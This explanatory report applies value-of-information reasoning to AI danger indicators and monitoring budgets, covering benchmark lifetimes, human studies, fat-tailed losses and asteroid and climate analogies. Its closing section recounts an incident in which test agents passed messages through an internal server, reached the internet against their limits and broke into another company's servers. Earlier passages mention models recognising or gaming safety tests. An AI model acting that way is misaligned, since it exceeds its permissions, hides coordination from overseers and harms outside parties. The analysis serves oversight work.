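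In the last row, the more easily triggered indicator is the better trigger for a human study, even though it is worth only 2.2 by itself, less than half as much as the safeguard indicator. It misses fewer dangerous models, and its many false alarms do little harm when a human study follows. A proxy used to trigger further study should therefore have a lower threshold than one used alone to make the decision.

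All of this depends on the human study being good enough to overturn an alarm. Suppose that "dangerous" means that AI help doubles a novice's odds of success, and that the study has a 36% chance of detecting this, as the laboratory trial did, and a 5% false-alarm rate. If the safeguard indicator raises an alarm and the study then finds nothing, the chance of danger is still 37%. That is above the 20% threshold, so the monitor takes the precaution anyway and the study is worth nothing. A clean result could justify skipping the precaution only if the study's sensitivity exceeded about 73%. A monitor who can't afford a study of that size does better to act on the proxy and spend the money elsewhere.

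If the developer holds the model back during the study, the study is worthwhile only if the loss from the delay is less than 6.2 (the study's value of 8.2 minus its cost of 2), or about a third of the loss from the full precaution. Eight weeks of laboratory work might stay within that limit, while eight months from first session to publication would not. A monitor can shorten the delay by recruiting participants and preparing the laboratory before any alarm, or by arranging in advance to see the results as soon as they are available.

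The staged rule's greatest weakness is that a dangerous model the proxy fails to flag never reaches a human study. If models learned to recognise the safeguard test and its sensitivity fell to 40%, the net value of the staged plan would drop from 5.65 to 2.69, well below the 4.70 from studying every model. The monitor would also see fewer alarms and might mistake this for a fall in risk.

Keeping a small random sample guards against this. In the software study, maintainers normally followed a staged rule, reviewing only the patches that the automatic grader had passed. METR also had them review 31 rejected patches, covering 27 issues, and they found a wrongly rejected patch on one issue. That is reassuring but not conclusive, because with 27 issues the true rate could be as high as 19%.

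Sampling whole models is much slower. Running human studies on 5% of the models that raised no alarm would reduce the staged plan's net value by only about 0.05 per model. Of those models, 2.4% are dangerous if the proxy's sensitivity is 80%, and 6.9% if it is 40%, but telling these rates apart would take more than a hundred human studies. No monitor will run that many studies on the scale of the 2025 laboratory trial. A monitor can get an earlier answer by testing the proxy on models that a laboratory has deliberately trained to hide an ability, and by using random checks only for measurements that consist of hundreds of small cases.

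## When to renew, suspend or drop an indicator

Even a good benchmark or human study eventually stops being useful, because AI systems have advanced beyond what it tests or because the decision it was meant to inform has passed. How much a monitor should pay for an indicator therefore depends on its useful life, the period in which its readings can still change a decision.

### Value over a lifetime

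Let v be the indicator's value per year, c its yearly running cost, B the cost of building it, L the time until it stops being informative, and d the delay before anyone can use the results. If running costs start only when the results do,

net value = (v − c) × (L − d) − B

The safeguard indicator is worth 4.6 per model, or 4.6 a year to a monitor that makes one release decision a year. Suppose it costs 4 to build and almost nothing to run, and stays informative for 14 months. It returns 4.6 × 14/12 = 5.4, a net gain of 1.4. If six months pass before anyone can use the results, as can easily happen with a human trial, only eight useful months remain and the indicator returns 3.1, a net loss of 0.9.

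Recovering the building cost takes 10.4 months of use, so any delay longer than 3.6 months makes the purchase a loss. A monitor with two release decisions a year recovers the cost in half that time and would still gain 2.1 after a six-month delay.

A benchmark often stops being useful when it saturates, meaning that systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Its value usually fades before then. If the value fell in a straight line from 4.6 a year to nothing over the 14 months, the indicator would return only 2.7, less than it cost. A six-month delay would cut this to 0.9, because the indicator is most valuable in those first six months.

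An alarm can become worthless while scores are still well below the maximum. Suppose it sounds whenever a model scores above a fixed mark on a test of a dangerous skill. As models improve, more of the harmless ones pass the mark. Once the alarm sounds for 44% of harmless models, it is worth nothing, even if it catches every dangerous one, because the chance that a model that sets it off is dangerous has fallen to the 20% threshold. The monitor can raise the mark, but only until scores bunch together near the maximum.

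### How long indicators have lasted

In July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. By September 2026 the benchmark was saturated, with GPT-6 Astra scoring 97.6% on a corrected set.

FrontierMath Tier 4 was less informative at the start, when one or two problems could change the ranking. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems in each of two runs, but not the same six. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro later raised the record from 19% to 31%. OpenAI funded the benchmark and had the solutions to 28 of the problems, which could have shortened the benchmark's life. But GPT-5.2 Pro solved only 18% of those 28 problems, compared with 50% of the 20 that Epoch AI had withheld.

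Faulty questions can also end a benchmark's usefulness, and the low scores they cause are easy to mistake for a limit of AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath problems. The June version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven. A system that failed those 19 problems but solved all the others would have scored 62% on the old version, and a monitor might have concluded that progress had stalled.

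Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* introduces a harder benchmark of 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. A system must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or about two problems. With a budget of $300 per problem, testing one model can cost up to $20,400. Scores have plenty of room to rise, but for now the benchmark separates leading systems as poorly as Tier 4 did at first. It may also lose its usefulness one problem at a time, since later models can read any published proof.

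OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and stopped using it in February 2026. It had audited 138 problems that models often failed, and found faulty tests in at least 59.4% of them. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation in July.

METR's time-horizon suite stayed useful for an even shorter time after its last enlargement. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In a February progress report, METR (2026) already described the enlarged suite as "nearly saturated". Only 5 of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer. On 8 May, 99 days after the enlargement,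 METR added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

These cases probably exaggerate how quickly indicators stop being useful in general, because benchmarks that fail attract attention. Expert surveys and incident counts have no maximum score and can stay useful for much longer. But a monitor who pays for a new test of leading models should probably plan for about a year of use, and less if the hardest items are only slightly too hard for the best current model.

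### What a break in the series costs

A renewed indicator measures something slightly different, so its scores may not be comparable with the old ones. When METR enlarged its task suite, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 earlier models, partly because some were no longer available. The estimated time horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, so the faster trend may partly reflect the change of test.

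Comparing scores across the break can be misleading. From GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5, the time horizon grew by a factor of 2.1 on the old suite and 1.5 on the new one. Comparing GPT-5's old score with Opus 4.5's new one would give a factor of 2.3, which is higher than the growth on either suite.

A single conversion factor wouldn't make results from the old and new task suites comparable. GPT-5's time horizon was 138 minutes on the old suite. Cutting that by 57%, the fall for one GPT-4 version, would predict 58 minutes on the new suite, but METR measured 214. The models used to link two versions therefore need to range from weak to strong, and they need to be available. METR ran two older models on the new tasks just before their developer withdrew them.

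Running old and new versions side by side shows where a change comes from. METR had also replaced the software that runs its tests, so it used both the old and new software to test five models on the old tasks and three models on the new tasks. The software explained a relatively small share of the change, but testing software can matter much more. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that scored either 63.7 or 48.8 on the MMLU knowledge test, depending on the software used.

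A correction to the analysis does less damage than a change of tasks, provided that someone has kept the raw results. METR models the chance of success on a task as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is how long the task takes a skilled person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. Until March 2026, METR's software penalised high values of β, which made the curves too flat. The strongest models succeed on most of the suite, so their curves reach 50% only near its longest tasks, and a flatter curve gets there later. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, as METR (2026) explained that month. METR could recalculate the earlier models from stored results, so the correction left no break in the series.

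Epoch AI repaired Tier 4 in a similar way in January 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes one problem with a faulty grader and another with a faulty statement. Epoch re-graded existing answers to the first problem and, for the second, re-ran only the models that had scored above 10%.

How much a break matters depends on how the monitor uses the series. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the uncertainty in how long tasks take people. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A decision that depends on the speed of progress is therefore safer than one that depends on whether a model has passed a time horizon of, say, eight hours. Speed is still an imperfect measure. The change of tasks moved METR's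 doubling time by about 20%, and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Scoring a model on both the old and new versions of a suite means running fewer tasks than two complete suites would require, because unchanged tasks need to be run only once. METR removed 15 tasks from its suite and changed the definitions of 40 others. To score a model on both versions, it would have to run the old versions of those 55 tasks as well as the 228 tasks in the new suite, or 24% more than the new suite alone.

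The benefit of an overlap can be large when an alarm depends on a cut-off. If scores run higher on the new scale and the monitor keeps the old cut-off, the safeguard indicator could become the more easily triggered one from earlier sections, and its value would fall from 4.6 to 2.2. An overlap that prevented this would be worth 2.4 per model.

Good records also make a break in an indicator less disruptive. METR displays both versions of its estimates and keeps a dated list of changes. In the repository that Batzner and colleagues describe, nobody can alter an accepted record, and corrections appear as explicit additions.

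### Keeping the chance to learn

An indicator that is worth nothing today may still be worth keeping. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry, in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974), showed that people take irreversible steps, such as building on wild land, too readily when they plan with average future values and ignore what they may learn later. Quasi-option value is the extra value of keeping a choice open because new information may arrive.

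Suppose a developer plans to publish a model's weights next year. Anyone could then copy and run the model, so nobody could undo the release. The only precaution available today costs 60, and at that price the safeguard indicator has no value. But there is a 30% chance that by next year someone will find a precaution that costs 20, and the indicator would then be worth 4.6.

Keeping the indicator running costs 0.5 a year. Suspending it costs 0.1 for storage this year and 0.5 for a restart, plus the usual running cost next year. Rebuilding it after dropping it costs 4.

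| Plan | Cost this year | Net value next year if the cheaper precaution appears | Expected net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep running | 0.5 | 4.1 | 0.73 |
| Suspend | 0.1 | 3.6 | 0.98 |
| Drop, and rebuild if needed | 0 | 0.1 | 0.03 |

A monitor who used the average cost of the precaution, 48, would drop the indicator, because the expected loss after an alarm is only 47. The chance to learn the true cost before deciding adds 0.3 × 4.1 = 1.23 to the value of keeping the indicator. This gain, called the quasi-option value, exceeds this year's upkeep of 0.5.

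This reasoning could justify keeping almost any indicator, so the monitor has to name the change that would make the indicator useful and estimate its probability. In this example, suspending the indicator is better than dropping it only if the cheaper precaution has at least a 3% chance of becoming available. For a fully saturated benchmark, a cheaper precaution would make no difference, because the scores still couldn't separate dangerous models from harmless ones.

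### Choosing between the three

An indicator is worth renewing when the decision it informs is still open and the problem lies in the test. The monitor should apply the lifetime formula to the new version alone, since the money spent on the old one can't be recovered. Renewal also has to start early. If a replacement takes six months to build and the current version lasts 14, work should begin in the eighth month.

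One warning sign is that readings start to depend more on the analyst's choices than on the model. In March 2026, METR put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours. Leaving out the public tasks lowered the estimate to about 7 hours. Separately, changing the data so that the model never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes improved the model's record but lowered the estimate from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve became steeper.

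METR said in January that it was working on harder tests, but its next update after the notice about 16 hours came 196 days later, on 20 November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). For the safeguard indicator, a gap of that length would mean a loss of 2.5.

Each renewal of this kind also costs more than the last. If time horizons double every four months, doubling the length of the longest tasks keeps the indicator useful for only four more months. Two more years would require tasks 64 times as long, or about 1,000 hours instead of 16. At the $150 an hour that METR paid developers in its 2025 trial, one person's attempt at such a task would cost about $154,000, compared with $2,400 for a 16-hour task. METR has saved money by estimating the length of most long tasks instead of timing people on them. Only 5 of its 31 tasks of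 eight hours or more had measured times. The estimates are considerably less precise than measured times. By METR's own analysis, 80% of them fall within a factor of four of the true length.

Eventually, switching to a different kind of indicator becomes a better use of the budget than extending the old one. METR's November update partly makes this switch. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it includes much longer tasks and open-ended ones that require judgement. In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models have plenty of room to improve on such tasks, but human scoring is likely to raise running costs and delay results.

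Suspension suits an indicator that works but currently has no decision to inform. The monitor should write down what would restart it. For the safeguard indicator, this could be the arrival of a precaution that costs less than 47% of the harm. Restarting must also take less time than the notice the monitor will get of the decision. Before suspending, the monitor should test every current model whose score it might need later, because developers may withdraw those models in the meantime.

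A monitor should drop an indicator permanently when none of its possible future readings would change a decision and no plausible event would alter that. This can happen when its questions leak or once the release it was meant to inform has taken place. The case for dropping an indicator is weaker when the reason is that another benchmark can predict its scores, as explained earlier. Dave and colleagues add that published scores influence research as well as measure it. Dropping a public safety test may therefore remove a reason for developers to do well on it.

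### Whether a saturated or silent indicator gives assurance

An indicator that never produces a surprise may still be worth its cost because it reassures people that nothing has gone wrong. This depends on what the indicator measures and what its users would do without it.

A saturated test of a dangerous skill can't give this assurance, because models that once would have failed it now pass. It can still settle a question about a lower threshold. For example, METR's old suite can show that a model has passed eight hours, but not that it is below 40 hours. A saturated test of good behaviour is more useful. If models normally refuse 99% of dangerous requests and a new version refuses 80%, the developer learns about the fault in time to fix it. Such tests are often cheap enough to keep for this purpose alone.

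The calculation already includes the value of assurance from a silent indicator, one that raises no alarms. When the precaution costs 4, the monitor would take it by default. Silence lets the monitor skip it, and the indicator's entire value of 1.3 comes from those cases. When the precaution costs 20, the monitor would skip it by default, so silence changes only how confident people feel. The indicator's value of 4.6 then comes entirely from the chance of an alarm.

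A long run without alarms is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Even if every model were harmless, the safeguard indicator would have only a 12% chance of giving 20 readings in a row without a false alarm. Such a run is reason to suspect that the indicator has stopped working, perhaps because models now recognise the test.

The monitor can check whether the indicator works by running it on a model that a laboratory has deliberately made dangerous. If it raises no alarm, the monitor should repair or replace it and stop treating the recent lack of alarms as reassuring. If it does raise one, the recent lack of alarms is better evidence that danger is rarer than the 10% assumed in the prior. That could justify suspending the indicator, which is worth nothing once the prior falls below about 3%.

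## Putting a price on warning of unprecedented events

The 3% cut-off applies to a danger that would cause a loss of 100. The events that worry AI monitors most would do far more harm and have never happened, so there is no track record for estimating their odds. The value of a warning about such an event depends partly on what people know about it.

Some unprecedented events have a small probability that is fairly well known. No asteroid has destroyed a city in recorded history, but astronomers can count the asteroids near Earth and calculate how often one should hit. Other events have a disputed probability. In the conditional-trees study, superforecasters gave AI-caused extinction by 2100 an average chance of 0.25%, and concerned experts gave it 17%. Decision theorists call this ambiguity. *Ambiguity and awareness* points out that Daniel Ellsberg's original article treated ambiguity as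 a property of the information behind a judgement, while later theorists usually treat it as a property of preferences. Still other events have no estimated probability because nobody has thought of them.

### Why an enormous loss does not justify unlimited spending

If a catastrophe would be bad enough, even a slight chance of averting it justifies almost any spending on precautions. The same reasoning often fails for spending on warnings.

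Suppose a monitor has one precaution, which costs C, prevents a loss of L completely and works with or without a warning. Without a warning, the monitor loses C by taking the precaution or pL on average by not taking it, and chooses the smaller. With perfect information, it takes the precaution only when the danger is real, at an average cost of pC. Therefore

value of perfect information = min(C, pL) − pC ≤ C(1 − p)

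The upper limit does not depend on L. Once pL exceeds C, the monitor should take the precaution without waiting for a warning, and perfect information can then save only the cost of needless precautions.

In the safeguard example, the precaution costs 20, so a warning can be worth at most 20 per model, however large the loss from the danger would be. At $100,000 per unit, as before, a danger that would cost $1 billion justifies spending at most $2 million per model on warning. A more expensive precaution raises the limit. If the only precaution were a year-long halt to development that cost $10 billion, information that reliably showed whether the halt was necessary could be worth nearly $10 billion.

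### The band of useful priors

If the loss in the safeguard example were 10,000 instead of 100, with everything else unchanged, the precaution would be worthwhile when the chance of danger was above 20/10,000, or 0.2%.

| Prior | Best choice without a reading | Value of perfect information | Value of the indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | No precaution | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | No precaution | 10.0 | 6.0 |
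| 0.2% | Either | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| 0.5% | Take the precaution | 19.9 | 7.9 |
| 1% | Take the precaution | 19.8 | 0 |
| 10% | Take the precaution | 18.0 | 0 |

The indicator has value only for priors between about 0.025% and 0.89%. Below that range, the chance of danger is too low to justify the precaution even after an alarm. At a prior of 0.01%, for example, an alarm raises it only to 0.08%. Above the range, the precaution is justified even without an alarm. At a prior of 1%, silence lowers the chance of danger to 0.22%, which is still high enough to act on. The original prior of 10% is above the range, so the indicator, which was worth 4.6 when the loss was 100, is worth nothing when the loss is 10,000.

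The ends of the band are easiest to calculate in odds, the probability of danger divided by the probability of no danger. The precaution is worthwhile when the odds exceed C/(L − C). An alarm multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.1 = 8, and silence multiplies them by 0.2/0.9, or 1/4.5. The band therefore runs from one eighth of the threshold odds to 4.5 times the threshold odds. The top is 36 times the bottom, and a larger loss lowers both ends but leaves that ratio unchanged.

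This is a problem when people disagree. The experts' 17% implies odds 82 times those implied by the superforecasters' 0.25%. If the two groups disagreed this much about a danger but agreed on its harm and the cost of the precaution, an indicator with these error rates could be useful to at most one of them. An indicator with a sensitivity of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5% could be useful to both, because the top of its band is 361 times the bottom.

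A funder may also have good reason to buy an indicator that none of its advisers would buy. Suppose half of them put the prior at 0.01% and the other half at 1%. Whatever the indicator showed, the first half would not take the precaution and the second half would, so all of them consider the indicator worthless. A funder that gives both views equal weight has a prior of 0.505% and should value the indicator at 7.8.

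### When a warning makes a better precaution possible

The limit of C(1 − p) assumes that the monitor can take the same precaution with or without a warning. But an early or detailed warning may make a cheaper precaution possible. Suppose an alarm identifies the dangerous ability, so that the developer can block that ability for 5 instead of delaying the whole model for 20. An alarm is then worth acting on at priors as low as 0.006%. The band also no longer has an upper limit. At a prior of 10%, the monitor still takes the full precaution when there is no alarm, but 17% of models trigger one, and each alarm saves 15, so the indicator is worth 2.55. Its value still can't exceed 20, because the monitor could spend 20 on the full precaution without it.

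A warning can also justify a larger precaution. Suppose the usual precaution costs 20 but prevents only half of the 10,000 loss, and a drastic one costs 500 and prevents all of it. At a prior of 1%, a monitor without a warning should take the usual precaution, for an expected loss of 20 + 50 = 70. With perfect information, it would take the drastic one only in the 1% of cases where the danger is real, for an expected loss of 5, so perfect information is now worth 65. The safeguard indicator is worth only 7.9, because an alarm raises the chance of danger to 7.5%, below the 9.6% needed to justify the drastic precaution. A warning meant to trigger drastic action therefore has to be more reliable than one meant to trigger the usual precaution.

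If no precaution works without a warning, the limit disappears. For example, nobody can deflect an asteroid before finding it. In such cases the value of perfect information is p(L − C), which grows with the loss, so the argument from enormous losses is correct. A funder should therefore start by asking what it could do without a warning. An AI developer could delay any model without a warning, but would have to know about a flaw to repair it.

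### Pricing an asteroid survey

NASA's *Study to Determine the Feasibility of Extending the Search for Near-Earth Objects* (2003) put a price on warning of an event with a fairly well-known probability. NASA already aimed to find 90% of near-Earth objects more than a kilometre across by 2008, and it asked a team of experts whether to search for smaller ones too. The team estimated that an object larger than a kilometre hits Earth about once every half a million years, and one large enough to get through the atmosphere about once every thousand years.

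Averaged over time, the risk remaining after 2008 was about 300 casualties a year. Tsunamis accounted for 53% of this, and most of the tsunami "casualties" represented property damage. The team valued a statistical life at $1.6 million by scaling a US figure of about $7 million down to average world income. Search systems costing between $236 million and $397 million could reduce the 300 casualties a year to fewer than 30. At $1.6 million each, 270 fewer casualties are worth $432 million a year, more than the total cost of any of these systems. Universe Today reports that the cheapest system would take 20 years and the most expensive would take seven.

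The team compared 28 possible systems with the existing search, called LINEAR. The table shows the total benefits of three of them, calculated from the study's costs and rates of return.

| System | Cost | Benefit after 10 years | After 20 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LINEAR for ten more years | $12.5 million | $2.3 billion | $3.2 billion | $11.1 billion |
| One-metre telescope in Hawaii | $31.6 million | $4.1 billion | $7.4 billion | $33.3 billion |
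| One-metre space telescope and four-metre ground telescope | $416.8 million | $4.4 billion | $9.2 billion | $46.9 billion |

All three systems look like excellent investments, but whether the most expensive one is worth the extra money depends on the time period. Over ten years, it adds about $300 million to the benefit of the Hawaiian telescope and costs $385 million more, so the extra spending is not worth it. Over 20 years, the same extra spending adds $1.8 billion of benefit. A funder who saw only that the most expensive system returned more than ten times its cost over ten years would miss that the Hawaiian telescope was the better choice for that period.

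Most of the value comes from cataloguing asteroids decades before they could hit. The study assumes people could then deflect any dangerous one, and it doesn't subtract the cost of deflection. A warning of days or months would allow only an evacuation, which saves people but few buildings. These short warnings also stop when the survey stops, whereas a catalogue remains useful.

Asteroid surveys are easier to price than AI indicators because they look for asteroids, which are common even though impacts are rare. The team could therefore simulate each system's sensitivity and check the simulation against LINEAR's real detections. The recommended target, a catalogue of 90% of hazardous objects larger than 140 metres, would remove about 90% of the risk from objects smaller than a kilometre under the lowest, middle and highest estimates of the hazard. The team left comets out of the target because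 they made up about 1% of the risk and were hard to catalogue. The B612 Foundation's *A Look at the 2017 Updated Report* describes a later NASA study that repeated the comparison with better impact models.

### Pricing climate satellites

The probability distribution for climate change is more disputed. *Value of Information for Climate Observing Systems* (Cooke, Wielicki and colleagues, 2014) estimates the value of CLARREO, a proposed satellite system that would measure climate trends more accurately. The paper assumes that society will cut emissions only once it is confident enough that a trend has crossed a trigger value. More accurate measurements would give society that confidence sooner, and the system's value is the damage that the earlier cuts prevent. The paper estimates this at $2 trillion to $30 trillion, depending on the details of the decision.

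Later calculations include the cost of cutting emissions, which the original left out. *Real Option Value for New Measurements of Cloud Radiative Forcing* (Cooke, Golub and colleagues, 2016) also replaces the temperature trend with a trend in how much sunlight clouds reflect, which depends more directly on how sensitive the climate is to carbon dioxide. The table gives the extra value of the better system in trillions of 2008 dollars. The discount rate is the yearly rate at which the calculation marks down future gains and losses.

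| Trigger and calculation | 2.5% discount rate | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, moderate cuts, damage prevented | 17.6 | 11.7 | 3.1 |
| Temperature, moderate cuts, after subtracting their cost | 9.9 | 5.9 | 1.0 |
| Temperature, best of three paths, after costs | 16.7 | 9.0 | 1.1 |
| Clouds, best of three paths, after costs | 38.9 | 19.9 | 2.0 |

Under moderate cuts, subtracting the cost of the precaution removes between 44% and 69% of the system's value. If society had committed to the strictest of the three paths, the better system would lose $1.2 trillion at a 5% discount rate, because it would trigger earlier cuts that cost more than they saved.

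If doubling carbon dioxide eventually warms the planet by between about 4°C and 5.9°C, the new system would trigger cuts in 2040 and the existing one between 2070 and 2080. The study gives a 57% chance that the eventual warming is below 3.2°C, in which case the cloud trigger never goes off and the new system changes nothing. Launching the new system five years late would lose 13% of its value at the lowest discount rate and 19% at the highest.

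Cooke and colleagues write that "information can have value only if it is used", and they present the trigger rule as a thought experiment, not a forecast of what society will do. But much of the value depends on that rule. A society that minimised its expected loss would not wait for 95% confidence before acting. If cutting emissions immediately were the better choice, more accurate measurements could save only the cost of unnecessary cuts, as in the formula for C(1 − p). Demanding more confidence makes the better system look more valuable. At a 2.5% discount rate, its value rises from $33 trillion at the lowest confidence level studied to $46 trillion at the highest. An AI indicator could likewise look very valuable because the analyst assumes the developer will ignore anything short of near certainty. Persuading the developer to act on weaker evidence might then be a better use of the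 money.

### Fat tails

These calculations need a finite expected loss. Weitzman (2008), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argues that the expected loss from an unprecedented catastrophe may not be finite. Limited data can't establish the true spread of possible outcomes. Averaging over all the plausible spreads gives a distribution with a fat tail, in which the probability of extreme outcomes falls only slowly as they get worse. If people are also sufficiently averse to ruin, the expected loss has no upper limit. This result is known as the dismal theorem.

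A simplified example shows how the tail can dominate. Suppose the chance of losing more than x is 1/x for any x above 1, and that no loss can exceed M. Then

expected loss = 1 + ∫₁ᴹ dx/x = 1 + ln M

The expected loss is 10.2 if the maximum loss is 10,000, 14.8 if the maximum is a million, and infinite if there is no maximum. If the chance of a loss greater than x fell as 1/x² rather than 1/x, the expected loss would never exceed 2. The result depends on the most extreme losses, for which there is no data.

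Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agrees that the choice of distribution matters but argues that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations don't meet. In the example, setting any maximum loss makes the expected loss finite, but the result may then depend on a maximum that someone had to guess.

If a precaution costing C would prevent the whole loss, the infinite expected loss in the dismal theorem is a reason to take it now. Perfect information is still worth no more than C(1 − p), where p is the probability of the danger. An indicator that ever misses the danger would be worth nothing, because the absence of a warning would still leave some chance of an infinite expected loss, and the precaution would be justified anyway. The theorem therefore supports taking precautions, but it supports warnings only when no precaution would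 work without one.

### Estimating sensitivity without cases

If there have been no dangerous cases, nobody can measure what share of them an indicator catches. Tests on harmless models, no matter how many, measure only its false-alarm rate.

The rule of three states that if an event has not occurred in n independent trials, its probability is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This is because an event with probability 3/n would be absent from all n trials only about 5% of the time. After 300 uneventful releases, the chance of a catastrophe per release is probably below 1%. Lowering this bound to 0.89%, the top of the band in the example with a loss of 10,000, takes about 340 uneventful releases, and lowering it to 0.025%, the bottom of the band, takes 12,000. These figures assume that the next model is like the earlier ones, which is doubtful when each is more capable than the last.

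The rule is more useful for drills on models that a laboratory has deliberately made dangerous. If the indicator catches 30 out of 30, it probably misses fewer than 10% of models like these. Relying on the indicator's silence takes much more evidence when a catastrophe is likely. With a loss of 10,000 and a prior of 10%, skipping the precaution when the indicator is silent is justified only if its sensitivity is above 98.4%, which would take about 185 drills without a miss to show.

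For an unlikely danger, an indicator's usefulness depends more on its false-alarm rate than on its sensitivity, and a monitor can measure the false-alarm rate on harmless models before any dangerous case exists. Reducing that rate from 10% to 1% lowers the bottom of the band from 0.025% to 0.0025%, while a sensitivity of 40% instead of 80% would only double it. Three hundred harmless tests without a false alarm would be enough to show that the false-alarm rate was below 1%.

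Drills should also test whether staff act on an alarm, because an alarm they ignore is worth as little as one that a developer conceals.

### Events that nobody has listed

*The value of information and the value of awareness* (Quiggin, 2013) compares the benefit of learning which possibility is true with the benefit of learning that a possibility exists. In its main example, two states of the world are equally likely, and a person must choose how much to prepare for each. Full preparation for a state yields a payoff of 2 if that state occurs.

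Someone aware of only one state prepares for it alone and earns 1 on average. Someone aware of both states who doesn't know which will occur splits preparation equally between them and earns y, which is between 1 and 2. Someone who knows which state will occur earns 2. The value of awareness is y − 1 and the value of information is 2 − y, so they always add to 1.

How the value divides between awareness and knowing which state to prepare for depends on whether preparing for one state reduces preparation for the other. If it reduces it by the same amount, y is 1, and awareness by itself is worth nothing. If full preparation for one state also works for the other, y is 2, and awareness provides all the value. A developer with one safety team and two possible dangers is closer to the first case, and needs to know where to send the team. Cutting test systems off from the internet is closer to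 the second case, because it protects against many dangers.

A monitor can't use the result to decide how much to spend on looking for unlisted dangers, because only someone who already knows the full list can calculate the value of awareness. The result also depends on how unaware people behave. In another version of Quiggin's example, the unaware person doesn't distinguish between the two states, happens to make the balanced choice and so gains nothing from awareness.

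Galanis shows in *The value of information under unawareness* that information can do harm when people misunderstand what their own changing awareness implies. An incomplete list of dangers can also make a free reading harmful in a simpler way. Suppose the precaution in the original safeguard example costs 4 and the monitor takes it by default. It also prevents an unlisted danger that has a 5% chance of causing the same loss of 100 and doesn't affect the indicator. When the indicator is silent, the monitor skips the precaution, thinking the remaining risk is only 2.4%. The true expected loss rises from 4 without the indicator to 6.7 with it. A monitor should ask what else a broad precaution prevents before dropping it because of a reassuring result.

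### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a timeline that can help assess which indicator would have been worth buying beforehand.

On 12 May, an agent that was supposed to work alone left a note for other agents on an internal server for software packages. By 26 May, an agent had used the server to reach the internet, which was also forbidden. An internal team noticed both behaviours in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alarm on 27 June and that staff traced it to agents using the server as a message board. The staff on call decided not to stop the evaluation.

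The agents' activity crashed the server on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing, and the agents regained internet access on 8 July. They began running commands on Hugging Face's machines on 11 July. They eventually ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems, according to Axios. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until 20 July.

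One possible indicator is the rate at which agents cheat during training. OpenAI later found that attempts to find hidden files and probe the limits of tools had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. But it had first used what it learned from the incident to make its monitor more sensitive, so the rise might have been harder to see in June.

Counting the tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved would have cost almost nothing. There were 198 of them among the evaluation's 898 tasks, and they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. The count would have been a poor alarm, because hard benchmarks normally contain unsolved tasks, but it would have been more useful for deciding which runs to watch closely.

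The best candidate is an alarm for any internet access by an agent that is supposed to have none. The rule is clear, so false alarms should be rare, and the first violation came 46 days before the break-in. Suppose a break-in costs 100, stopping the tests to investigate costs 2 and prevents it, and the alarm costs 0.1 a month to run. With a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the alarm is worth running if the chance of a break-in is above about 0.15% a month. If the sensitivity were only 40%, that threshold would be 0.31%. A buyer could therefore have made the right decision while very unsure about both the chance of a break-in and the alarm's sensitivity.

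But OpenAI already had much of this information. Another sensor would have added little unless somebody had acted on its readings, and the leaders who handled the server incident in July did not understand why the message board mattered. A rule set in advance to stop testing whenever isolated agents reached the internet might have been worth more than any new measurement. Axios quotes OpenAI admitting that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Whether the decision on 27 June was unreasonable at the time depends on how many similar alarms had turned out to be harmless.

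### Break-even priors, minimum coverage and investigators

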